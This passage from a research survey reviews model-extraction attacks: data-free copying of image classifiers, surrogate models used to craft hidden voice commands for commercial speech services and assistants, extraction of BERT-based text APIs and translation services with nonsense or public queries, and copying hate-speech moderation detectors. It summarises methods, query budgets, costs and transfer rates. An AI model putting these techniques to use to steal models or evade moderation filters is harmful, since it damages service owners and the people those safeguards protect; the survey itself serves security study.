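| Sanyal and colleagues (DFMS) | Hard | 8 million | 160 | 84.51% |
| Beetham and colleagues | Hard | 20 million | 400 | 78.72% |
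| Rosenthal and colleagues (DisGUIDE) | Hard | 8 million | 160 | 87.93% |

DisGUIDE's biggest advantage is that it needs fewer queries. It matched Truong and colleagues' 88.1% accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries, or 63 per training sample. With 8 million soft-label queries it reached 93.36%, and the next 12 million added less than 1 percentage point. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000. At that rate, the last 12 million would cost up to $60,000.

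Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. When Beetham and colleagues re-ran DFMS on their own target, it scored 79.61% with hard labels, about 5 points below the published result. Training with two surrogates for another million queries then raised that score to 85.06%, so the methods can be combined.

Copying a classifier is much harder when it has 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, DFMS reached 43.56% accuracy with 10 million hard-label queries, using images of shapes as its reference data. DisGUIDE reached 62.04% with the same budget. The target models were about 78% accurate.

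### Small budgets with diffusion models

Some attacks from 2025 and 2026 send far fewer queries because they start from a pretrained diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allows 5,000 hard-label queries for CIFAR-10, or 0.1 per training sample. For subsets of ImageNet, its budgets range from 30 to 1,000 queries. The attack sends each picture to the target once, and training the CIFAR-10 surrogate takes ten minutes on one graphics card.

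*DiMEx* (2026) also uses a diffusion model, but it searches the compact codes from which the model generates images instead of adjusting pixels. Its budget is typically below 100,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' attack with Stable Diffusion images, described in the first section, also stayed below one query per training sample.

The researchers chose these budgets as limits, so they don't show that 5,000 queries produce as good a copy as 20 million. DisGUIDE's 94.02% is the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy among the attacks in this section. An attacker who writes prompts for a diffusion model also has to know roughly what the target classifies. If the prompt asks for a horse, the attacker already has a good idea of the label, so the target's output probably adds little.

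### What counts as data-free

All of these attacks carry the label "data-free", but they depend on real images to very different degrees.

| Attack | What the generator learned from before the attack |
|---|---|
| Truong, Kariyappa, Beetham, Rosenthal and their colleagues | Nothing |
| DFMS with shapes | 50,000 computer-drawn pictures |
| DFMS with photographs | Real photographs, such as part of CIFAR-100 |
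| Attacks with Stable Diffusion | The vast collection of pictures used to train it |

When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the shapes with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.51% to 92.06% with the same 8 million queries. On CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 photographs raised it from 43.56% to 72.83%. DFMS with photographs fits the looser definition of a data-free attack, because the final surrogate learns only from generated images, but it doesn't fit the strict one. Their comparison tables mark both versions as data-free, and also Knockoff Nets, even though it sends real photographs to the target.

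Beetham and colleagues object that even the shapes break the truly data-free setting. This seems too strict if the question is what an attacker must collect, since anyone can draw shapes with a short program. The initial training of the generator and surrogate does matter, though. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) reports that without it, the soft-label version of DFMS fell from 89.6% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10.

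### Adversarial examples from data-free surrogates

Most of these studies evaluate the surrogate by its accuracy, but Beetham and colleagues also used their surrogates to make adversarial examples. They altered CIFAR-10 photographs by at most 3/255 per pixel, using an attack that takes several small gradient steps. The table gives the share of altered photographs that the target misclassified, counting any wrong label as a success.

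| Source of the adversarial examples | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, Truong and colleagues' method | 83.59% | 54.71% |
| Surrogate, two-surrogate method | 91.04% | 62.21% |
| Surrogate, DFMS | 81.97% | 72.40% |

For comparison, adversarial examples made on a separate model trained on the target's own training data fooled the target 55.01% of the time, and those made on the target itself succeeded 96.78% of the time. The soft-label surrogates were less accurate than a normally trained classifier, yet their adversarial examples transferred far better. Beetham and colleagues explain that millions of queries bring the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's. This is good evidence that training on the target's outputs helps reconnaissance, at least with a very large budget. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of transfer. With hard labels, the two-surrogate method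 and DFMS produced almost equally accurate surrogates, but DFMS's transfer rate was 10 points higher.

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trains a surrogate mainly to craft adversarial examples that fool the target. Its generator has a separate branch for each class, and the attacker trains each branch to produce images that the surrogate assigns to that class. On CIFAR-10, the soft-label surrogate was only 25.15% accurate, but 59.71% of its adversarial examples fooled the target, about the same rate as for a model trained on the real training set. The surrogate's architecture mattered much more than its accuracy. The success rate was 59.71% with a ResNet-50, 31.70% with a ResNet-18, and 93.13% with a VGG-13, which closely resembles the VGG-16 target. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could get any of these results.

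DaST's best-known result is an attack on an example digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, which the researchers set up as a web service. After 20 million hard-label queries, 98.35% of the adversarial examples fooled the classifier, compared with 66.25% of those made using a model trained on real MNIST digits. The target was weak, with 91.93% accuracy, and the alterations were large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.17. Papernot and colleagues had fooled hosted digit classifiers at similar rates with at most 6,400 queries and 100 real digits, although they allowed larger alterations.

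The researchers also tested a direct query attack on the same classifier. It succeeded every time with alterations of about the same size, using an average of 671 queries per adversarial example. At that rate, training a surrogate with 20 million queries saves queries only if the attacker needs more than about 30,000 adversarial examples. With soft labels, DaST's success rate levelled off after 2 million queries, which lowers that threshold to about 3,000.

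## Speech recognition services: a partial surrogate from about 1,500 queries

A speech recognition service turns a recording into text, and voice assistants act on that text. The adversarial examples in this section are mostly short song clips, altered so that the service transcribes a command that listeners are unlikely to notice. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) made such clips for services run by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Their surrogates imitated each service on only about ten phrases, and a public speech model supplied the rest. They reported using about 1,500 queries per service. The researchers ran most of their tests in October 2019 and contacted the companies.

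### A larger surrogate that failed

The researchers also attacked Google's service for short voice commands using a surrogate without the public model, a simpler approach that had worked on digit classifiers. About 5,100 queries gave them almost 24 hours of training audio for four commands. The surrogate produced an example that worked on the service for only one of the four, and that example failed on a Google Home speaker. The paper reports this as 25% transferability and contrasts it with Papernot and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers, for which 800 queries were enough.

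The two studies define success differently. Papernot and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues needed the service to return one particular command. They counted a command as a success if at least one example worked, so with four commands, their success rate could only change in steps of 25 percentage points.

A speech recognizer is also harder to copy than a digit classifier. A typical service cleans the recording, extracts acoustic features, estimates which speech sounds are present, and uses a language model to choose a likely sentence. A surrogate has to imitate the combined effect of these stages. The inputs are much larger too. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical speech input at nearly 100,000 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

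A speech service may also return no text, and the attacker then learns little about how to change the recording next. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) blended a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and Google's image service labelled the result a cat with 89% confidence. But when they mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward", Google's speech service returned no text.

Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between speech models. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found very little transfer even between models with the same architecture. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they used an older method to make examples on a public model. Google's service recognised only fragments of a few of them, such as "Hey Google".

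### Training data for ten phrases

An attacker who wants a device to obey a few commands only needs to copy how the service handles those commands. Chen and colleagues therefore chose ten phrases for each target, such as "turn off the light". For IBM, which had no voice assistant, they used ten ordinary sentences.

Five text-to-speech services read these phrases aloud in 14 synthetic voices, so the researchers needed no recordings of real people. They made more clips by changing the speed and adding noise. They sent the clips to the target, which returned a transcript and a confidence score. They kept a clip only if the transcript was correct and the confidence was high enough.

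| Service | Minimum confidence | Audio kept |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.8 | 4.61 hours |
| Microsoft | 0.8 | 6.83 hours |
| Amazon | 0 | 3.11 hours |
| IBM | 0.8 | 4.26 hours |

The image attacks used the target to label pictures, but here the attacker already knows the words in each clip and uses the target's output only to decide whether the clip stays in the training set. Chen and colleagues argue that this still reveals something about the target, because services differ in which distorted clips they transcribe correctly. The surrogate is trained only on clips that the target transcribed correctly, so it learns nothing from the clips that the target got wrong, which might also have helped to locate the target's limits.

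A surrogate trained only on ten phrases would overfit to them, so the researchers added 7.35 hours of ordinary speech from Mini LibriSpeech, a public collection. When they varied the amount of extra speech in tests against Microsoft's service, one hour was enough to produce working examples for eight of the ten commands, and any amount from three to 40 hours was enough for all ten. The extra speech came with transcripts, so it required no queries.

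Finally, the researchers paired each surrogate with ASpIRE, a larger public speech model unrelated to the targets. The attack uses the two models in turn to alter a song. Chen and colleagues argue that speech models have enough in common for the public model to bring the audio close to the desired command, after which the surrogate adjusts it to the particular service.

### Results by service and device

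The table gives the number of commands, out of ten, for which the researchers found at least one working example. Google offered separate models for phone calls and for short commands.

| Service | Public model alone | Public model and surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone calls | 10 | 10 |
| Google, short commands | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |

The surrogate made a large difference on three of these services. It was unnecessary for Google's phone-call model, where attacks built with the public model alone had already succeeded on every command.

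The researchers then played the clips through a loudspeaker to voice assistants. For IBM, they recorded the sound on a phone and sent the recording to the service. A command counted as a success if an example worked at least twice in up to 30 plays. Because this rule is lenient, the last column below gives the share of plays that worked, pooled across all the successful commands.

| Device | Public model alone | Public model and surrogate | Plays that worked |
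|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 | 49% |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 | 59% |
| IBM, recorded | 3 | 10 | 53% |

The paper's headline 98% success rate means that 49 of 50 commands succeeded. A single play of one of those examples worked a little more than half the time.

The attack did badly on the Amazon service that the researchers had queried, but it worked for every command on the Echo. The service failed to recognise even some unaltered synthetic commands that the Echo always understood. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two use different models, or that the Echo has a lower threshold for accepting a command.

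### What the surrogate contributed

Chen and colleagues tested each half of the attack against Google's short-command service, using four commands per test. The surrogate without the public model, which is the failed baseline described above, succeeded on one of the four commands despite having five times as much training audio. The paper does not mention adding ordinary speech to that audio, so overfitting may have contributed to the failure.

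In the other test, the researchers kept the public model and paired it with a second model trained only on Mini LibriSpeech. This version also succeeded on one of the four commands on the service, and on none when they played the examples to Google Home. The full attack had worked on all four on the service. Both parts of the full attack therefore seem necessary, although four commands are a small sample.

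The second test has a more important limitation because it removed the synthetic phrases altogether, so it does not show whether the surrogate needed Google's answers or only training on the right phrases. A fairer comparison would train a surrogate on the same synthetic clips without sending them to any service. If that surrogate did as well, the attack would need no construction queries.

Some other results suggest that the target's answers mattered less than the paper implies. Apple offered no public speech service, so the researchers could not train a surrogate for Siri. They played it seven examples made for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and all seven worked in January 2019. The Echo also carried out every command, although the researchers had trained the surrogate on answers from a service that behaved quite differently from the Echo.

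However, other evidence suggests that each surrogate learned something specific to its own target. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) repeated the attack on five services and had an average success rate of 70%, but the rate fell to 30% when an example had to fool at least four services at once.

### What the 1,500 queries include

The stated query count does not match the amount of training audio. Chen and colleagues describe "about 1500 queries" of about 25 seconds each, which comes to

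$$1{,}500 \times 25 \text{ seconds} = 37{,}500 \text{ seconds} \approx 10.4 \text{ hours.}$$

The surrogate for Google's service trained on 4.61 hours of synthetic commands. At 25 seconds per query, that is only about 660 queries.

Filtering is the most likely explanation. The paper gives 4.61 hours as the amount left after filtering, so 44% of the audio sent to Google's service would have passed the filter. On the same assumption, the shares for the other services range from 30% for Amazon to 66% for Microsoft. The failed baseline fits this explanation less well. Its 5,100 queries would come to about 35 hours of audio, of which the researchers kept 23.86 hours, or 67%, at the same confidence level. The higher share is plausible because they had picked four commands on which the full attack already worked. The paper does not show this calculation, and 1,500 may be a round figure for all four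 services.

Each 25-second query was much longer than a short command. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack, their synthetic training data was 14,569 filtered clips totaling 6.8 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per clip. They also used 3,000 extra clips for some commands, so the average would be shorter if the total includes them. If the original clips were similar, each query probably held about 15 of them joined together, and sending them one at a time would take roughly 22,000 queries.

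Minutes of audio are a better measure of this attack than the number of queries, partly because services charge by the minute. Guo and colleagues calculate that 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each come to 625 minutes, which would cost $15 at the Google price they list.

The 1,500 queries cover only the training of the surrogate. The attack sends more queries while it alters a song, to check whether the command has started to appear in the target's transcript. Checking every version would be expensive and might look suspicious, so the attack waits a set number of steps between checks. It shortens the wait when the transcript contains some of the command's words. For example, two matching words would reduce a wait of 30 steps to ten.

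Chen and colleagues do not report how many of these per-example queries they used. Guo and colleagues assume about 100 six-second queries for each new example. On that assumption, one example for each of the ten phrases would add 1,000 queries and 100 minutes of audio, bringing the total to 2,500 queries and 725 minutes, not counting clips played to a device.

An attacker who needs to learn less about the target can use fewer queries. *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on services that identify who is speaking. Most such services first extract features from a voice, using one of a few standard methods. The attack took about 300 queries to work out which method a service used, and could then produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries. The paper reports a success rate close to 100% on four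 commercial services. The comparison with speech recognition is loose, because a speaker recognition service only has to match a voice, while a speech recognition service has to produce a whole sentence.

### Later tests of the same attack

Two teams have repeated the attack on newer versions of the services, with ten commands each.

| Service | Zheng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
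| Google | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 7 |
| iFlytek | 7 | 6 |
| Average success | 54% | 70% |

Both averages are lower than the original results, mainly because of the three Chinese services, which Chen and colleagues had not tested. The two teams also got different results for Google. With ten commands per service and two years between the studies, it is hard to tell how much of that difference is due to chance, updates to the service, or training details.

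An attacker can apparently manage without confidence scores. Wu and colleagues note that services had begun to hide these scores, so they left out the step that filters clips by confidence and still succeeded on nine of ten commands for both Google and Microsoft. Zheng and colleagues kept the step for those two services and did worse. However, neither team tested the attack with and without the step on the same service.

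Updates to the target can also make old examples useless. The clips that fooled Siri in January 2019 stopped working in July. The researchers suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech over music, because ordinary mixtures of a song and a spoken command mostly failed too. Wu and colleagues' 2023 results suggest that a newly trained surrogate can still work years later, but the attacker has to repeat the construction queries.

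### Searching with queries for each example

Zheng and colleagues attacked speech services without training a surrogate. Their attack, Occam, queries the service directly and needs only the transcript. It uses 30,000 queries per example, or 10,000 on Google, so ten examples for one service would take 300,000 queries, or 100,000 on Google. Occam succeeded on all ten commands against each of five services.

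Occam's 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks. The search starts from audio that the service already transcribes as the command, and it keeps only changes that preserve the transcript. Five other direct attacks in the same comparison also scored 100%. What the queries improve is how close the result sounds to the original recording, which researchers measure with the signal-to-noise ratio:

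$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{alteration}}}$$

Here $P$ is the average power of each sound, and a higher ratio means a fainter alteration. Occam averaged 14.37 decibels, so the original recording had about 27 times the power of the alteration. The other direct attacks averaged between 6.17 and 8.53 decibels with the same number of queries. Zheng and colleagues' copy of the surrogate attack averaged 9.23 decibels, so the original recording had about eight times the power of the alteration.

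Guo and colleagues needed far fewer queries because they set an easier goal. Their attack plays a short sound while a person is speaking to a device, so that the service transcribes the person's words incorrectly. When any transcription error counted as success, they made 148 examples with about 44,000 queries, or roughly 300 each. They needed more queries when the service had to output a particular wrong word, such as "left" instead of "right".

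| Service | Queries for any error | Queries for a chosen error | Time for a chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 345 | 1,997 | 10 minutes |
| Microsoft | 251 | 1,232 | 12 minutes |
| Amazon | 215 | 1,229 | 9 hours |
| IBM | 314 | 1,548 | 35 minutes |

The attack on Amazon's service needed the fewest queries but took by far the longest, because the service took 26 seconds to answer each one, compared with 0.29 seconds for Google's.

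The attack found a chosen error in only 68% of cases. The averages in the table leave out failures, so the figures for Google and IBM exclude the one test phrase, out of four, that never worked on either service. If a failed attempt uses as many queries as a successful one, the average rises from 1,500 queries per success to about 2,200.

### Using public models alone

The remaining attacks do not train on the target's outputs and make few or no queries. Zheng and colleagues made examples on a single public model, which Chen and colleagues had also used, and played them to five voice assistants. This attack, NI-Occam, succeeded on 52% of commands within three plays. Wu and colleagues later sent examples made in the same way directly to five online services, where only 24% succeeded. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for Amazon, whose device accepted commands that its online service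 did not.

Wu and colleagues' own attack uses no speech model. It compares acoustic features calculated on the attacker's computer, and queries the target only to tune one setting and test the results. Their search range suggests that about seven values are enough, so trying each on ten commands would take about 70 queries per service. The attack succeeded on every command against all five services. When Fang and colleagues repeated it in 2024, it succeeded on 27 of 40 commands across four services and on none for Alibaba, possibly because Alibaba had updated its model.

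Fang and colleagues removed the tuning queries as well. Their ZQ-Attack makes each example using four small public models with different designs. It succeeded on all ten commands against services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, against Siri and Amazon's Alexa, and against Whisper large-v3, then the latest version of OpenAI's public speech model. It also worked on a further 20 commands against the four services. Making an example took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

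The average success rate was 81% with one public model and nearly 99% with two. Even 81% is far higher than the 26% that Chen and colleagues achieved on devices with one public model in 2019, although the targets and methods were different. Fang and colleagues also saw signs that more accurate speech models were easier to fool, perhaps because they pick up fainter sounds. If that pattern holds, attackers could have less need for a surrogate as services improve.

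These results need caution for three reasons. ZQ-Attack starts from a faint recording of the real command, so part of what transfers may be ordinary speech that a sensitive model can still recognize. OpenAI's service ran a version of Whisper that anyone could download, although the researchers treated it as a black box. Finally, a command counts as a success if any of its examples works, but an attacker who makes no queries cannot check in advance which ones do. On the two voice assistants, an average of 6.6 of the ten examples per command worked, so an attacker who picked one at random would succeed about two times in three.

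### Comparing the query counts

| Attack | Construction queries | Queries per example | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 1,500 for ten phrases | About 100 (assumed) | Whole command |
| Zheng and colleagues, Occam | None | 30,000, or 10,000 on Google | Whole command |
| Guo and colleagues, any error | None | About 300 | Any wrong text |
| Guo and colleagues, chosen error | None | About 1,200 to 2,000 | Chosen wrong text |
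| Wu and colleagues | None, but some 70 for tuning | Only to test it | Whole command |
| Zheng and colleagues, NI-Occam | None | None | Whole command |
| Fang and colleagues, ZQ-Attack | None | None | Whole command |

Comparison tables in later papers put these figures in a single column. Guo and colleagues list about 1,500 queries for both their own attack and Chen and colleagues' attack, although theirs is the count for a single example and Chen's is the count for a surrogate covering ten phrases. Fang and colleagues report about 10,000 queries for Occam in their summary of earlier work and 30,000 in their own experiment.

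The queries also differ in length. Guo and colleagues' queries last about one second, so 1,500 of them total 25 minutes of audio, compared with 625 minutes for Chen and colleagues' surrogate. With 100 further queries per example, the surrogate attack needs fewer queries in total than Guo and colleagues' attack for two or more examples, but less audio only for 42 or more.

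## Text classifiers and translation services: nonsense queries and public sentences

Image attacks that shift a query along a gradient do not carry over directly to text, because text consists of separate words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot move a word slightly from "good" towards "bad". Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried a version that swaps whole words and had limited success. The attacker's compensating advantage with text is that anyone can download millions of real sentences.

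The researchers therefore sent either random words or text from Wikipedia, usually with as many queries as the target had training examples. The surrogates reached 87% to 98% of the targets' scores in every test but one, where training failed. The researchers had trained the targets themselves from BERT, a public language model that learned by filling in missing words in a large body of text. To adapt BERT to a task, a developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network a little further on labelled examples. The attacker started from the same public model.

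### Building queries by rule

The attack covered four tasks. One target classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another took two sentences and classified the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. The other two answered questions about a paragraph, one by selecting a run of words from it and the other with yes or no.

For the sentiment task, a random query contains words drawn from the 10,000 most common in Wikipedia, up to the length of a real sentence. A Wikipedia query is a real sentence with its rare words replaced by random common ones.

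Sentence pairs need more care because when the two sentences had nothing in common, the target almost always answered "neutral" or "contradiction", and the surrogate learned little from them. The researchers instead made the second sentence by copying the first and replacing three of its words at random. With Wikipedia sentences, this raised the surrogate's accuracy from 52.0% to 76.0%.

For the target that picks out answers from a passage, the attackers made each question by drawing 5 to 15 words at random from the passage, putting a word such as "what" or "where" in front, and adding a question mark. A made-up example in this style pairs the passage "of harbour the 1954 Margaret, council and northern to seven railway his Dublin written" with the question "Where seven the council Dublin written?" The target has to answer with words from the passage, perhaps "northern". Without the question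 word and question mark, the score of a surrogate trained on random passages fell from 79.1 to 71.0.

### Accuracy and agreement by task

The table gives each surrogate's accuracy on real test inputs and then its agreement with the target. The scores for picking out an answer are F1 scores, which give partial credit when the chosen words overlap with the correct ones.

| Task | Queries | Target | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia |
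|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| Picking out an answer | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| Yes or no | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| Yes or no, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | 76.1% | not given | 72.7% / 84.7% |

The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, because a model that always gives the more common answer scores 62.1%. The target scores 14 percentage points higher than that, and the surrogate less than 5 points higher. With 50 times as many queries, the surrogate's margin rises to about 11 points.

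Hard labels reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on the three tasks where the researchers tried them with Wikipedia queries. Knockoff Nets surrogates lost far more accuracy when classifying bird species, where the target had 200 classes instead of two or three.

A surrogate that closely matched its target on real inputs could still differ from it on others. The surrogate that learned to pick out answers from Wikipedia passages had an agreement score of 86.6 on real questions but 59.2 on new nonsense questions of the kind it had trained on.

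### Why a pretrained surrogate can learn from nonsense

A model's answers to nonsense are partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The models' agreement score was 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. The queries on which they agreed made better training data, but an attacker with access to only one target could not select queries this way.

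People could not understand even these better queries well. When three annotators answered nonsense questions on which all five models had agreed, they matched the models' answer 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 77% on real questions. The annotators mostly looked for words that the question shared with the passage. The surrogate may learn similar cues, such as where the answer tends to be relative to those words.

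A pretrained surrogate can learn from such weak hints because it already represents how words relate to one another. The researchers tested this with QANet, a small question-answering network without BERT's pretraining. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, but 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. Replacing real questions with Wikipedia queries thus lowered QANet's score by about 21 points, whereas the BERT surrogate trained with Wikipedia queries scored only 4.5 points below its target. When the researchers also removed QANet's ready-made numerical representations of individual words, its score with random words fell to 43.2.

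A mismatch between the surrogate's pretrained model and the target's lowered the score less. BERT comes in a large version with 24 layers and a small one with 12. On sentence pairs, the small surrogate scored 72.5% against a large target, while the large surrogate scored 77.8%. Against a small target, the large surrogate still scored slightly higher, at 76.3% compared with 75.7%. On the task of picking out answers, using XLNet, a stronger pretrained model with a different design, as the surrogate raised the score from 86.1 to 89.2. The attacker therefore gains more from a strong surrogate than from matching the target's design.

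A surrogate can gain abilities that its target lacks. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues used nonsense queries to copy a single-language target into a multilingual surrogate, which then did the task far better than the target in several other languages.

### Smaller budgets and better sentences

Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the score of a model with the target's design, trained on a tenth of the real, labelled data.

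| Task | A tenth of the queries, random words | A tenth, Wikipedia | Ten times the queries, Wikipedia | A tenth of the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 75.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 59.1% | 68.0% | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| Picking out an answer | 60.6 | 72.4 | 89.4 | 84.1 |
| Yes or no | not given | 62.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

For sentiment classification, a model trained on about 6,700 Wikipedia queries did nearly as well as one trained on 67,000, and using 670,000 brought no further improvement. Classifying sentence pairs was much harder, and about 39,000 real labelled pairs produced a better model than 3.9 million queries built from Wikipedia.

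Choosing sentences at random works badly with only a few hundred queries. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) found that a live hate-speech service put up to 30 times as many random sentences in one class as in the other, leaving the surrogate with few examples of the rarer class. They used a public language model to find Wikipedia sentences related to the task, grouped similar ones and sent one from each group. The table gives the surrogates' average agreement with the team's own target models, which returned only hard labels.

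| Target | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| Film reviews, short | 201 | 67.8% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews, long | 320 | 63.2% | 79.9% |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 81.9% |

Results at these budgets also depend heavily on luck. With 201 random sentences, agreement on short film reviews averaged 67.8% over ten runs, but the best run reached 80.7%. Reporting only the best run could make random selection look almost as good as careful selection. Dai and colleagues also tried random words, which did not work well. This does not contradict the earlier study, because its smallest sentiment budget was more than 30 times as large.

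### Estimated cost and detection

Krishna and colleagues estimated that, at Google's commercial rates, the main attacks would cost $62 for sentiment, $388 for sentence pairs, $115 for picking out answers and $5 for yes-or-no questions. The larger yes-or-no attack, with 471,350 queries, would cost $516. Google sold no service for the last three tasks, so the researchers used its prices for sentiment and entity analysis. They warn that free allowances and different pricing models could change the totals considerably.

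The estimates also assume that the service answers every query. The researchers trained a filter to recognise nonsense, and it was at least 99% accurate on random-word queries for the two tasks they tested. In another test, the target could label questions unanswerable and labelled 97% of random-word queries that way. The resulting surrogate scored 48.8, compared with 80.4 for the target. An attacker can avoid such filters by sending real text, but while sentences for sentiment tasks are easy to find, matched pairs and questions about a paragraph are harder.

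### Adversarial text made on the surrogates

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial examples, which Krishna and colleagues did not. The researchers first used public product reviews or news articles to copy four target BERT classifiers that returned full probabilities. To make an adversarial example, they used the surrogate's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, then put typing errors in those words. In the table, transfer means the share of altered texts that the target misclassified.

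| Target task | Queries | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Transfer | Transfer, five times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| News topics | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 76.5% |

The blog-topic copy was the least accurate relative to its target but had the highest transfer rate. Accuracy also predicted transfer poorly in the architecture tests. On news topics, a large BERT surrogate was 91.0% accurate when it copied a large target and 90.7% accurate when it copied a small one, but the transfer rate fell from 59.3% to 37.2%.

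### Copying translation services

A translation service returns a whole sentence instead of a label. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the live English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences from a public translation dataset and trained a new network on the German text that came back. They received no probabilities and did not use the dataset's own German translations.

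They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The table also gives the BLEU score between each service's translations and its surrogate's, and the transfer rates for two kinds of adversarial input.

| Service | Service's BLEU | Surrogate's BLEU | BLEU between the two | Transfer, reversed word | Transfer, garbled text |
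|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

These scores come from news articles, which resemble the sentences the researchers sent. On transcripts of talks, the surrogates still came within 0.9 BLEU of the services. A BLEU score of 65 to 69 between two systems is also high, since two networks that differed only in their random seed scored 62.1 against each other in a separate German-to-English test.

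The researchers did not test how few queries would have been enough for the live services. In local experiments, a surrogate learned more slowly from parliamentary speeches than from the talks used to train the target. With three times as much text, the surrogate reached 33.9 BLEU, compared with 34.6 for the target.

Real sentences can be harder to find in other languages. For Nepali to English, the researchers used about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from a web crawl. Their surrogate scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system. Google's translations were especially valuable here because public systems were so much worse.

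The reversed-word attack changed about a tenth of the input to turn one chosen word in the translation into its opposite. The garbled-text attack scrambled an input while keeping its original translation, so apparent nonsense could be translated as a threat. The transfer rates count only inputs that had already worked on the surrogate. Across all 200 inputs, the reversed-word attack succeeded on about 19% with Google, 10% with Bing and 18% with Systran.

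Training on a service's answers roughly doubled transfer. When the researchers attacked a network trained on the public human translations instead, 8.8% of the adversarial inputs transferred to Google. They describe this as about half the surrogate's rate, which is consistent with the 17.5% for garbled text.

The estimated cost depends on how the attacker gets the translations. The English-to-German queries would have cost $12,803 through Google's paid service and $6,000 through Bing's. The paper's headline figure of $10 covers only renting machines to collect translations from a free web page, which would take about 6,200 machine-hours at five seconds per sentence.

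*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that these services support more than 100 languages, so copying one in full would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times and finding real text in every language. At that point, an attacker might as well build a translation system from scratch. This is a good argument against copying a whole service, but many customers and attackers looking for adversarial inputs need only one language pair.

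### Hate-speech detectors in 2026

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attempt to copy three hate-speech detectors: two commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, and a public model called TweetHate. The original study, *HateBench* (2025), used text that six language models had written about various identity groups. The balanced set of hateful and harmless examples contained 7,282 texts. The researchers trained each surrogate on 80% of them (about 5,826) and kept the rest for testing.

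The 2026 team used the same texts and built a new collection of 10,953 texts using nine language models. OpenAI had retired the moderation model used in the original study, so the team copied its successor. The table gives each surrogate's agreement with its target. RoBERTa is a later and slightly larger relative of BERT.

| Target | Surrogate | Original study | Repeat, same texts | Repeat, new texts |
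|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 95.5% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Perspective | BERT | 95.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
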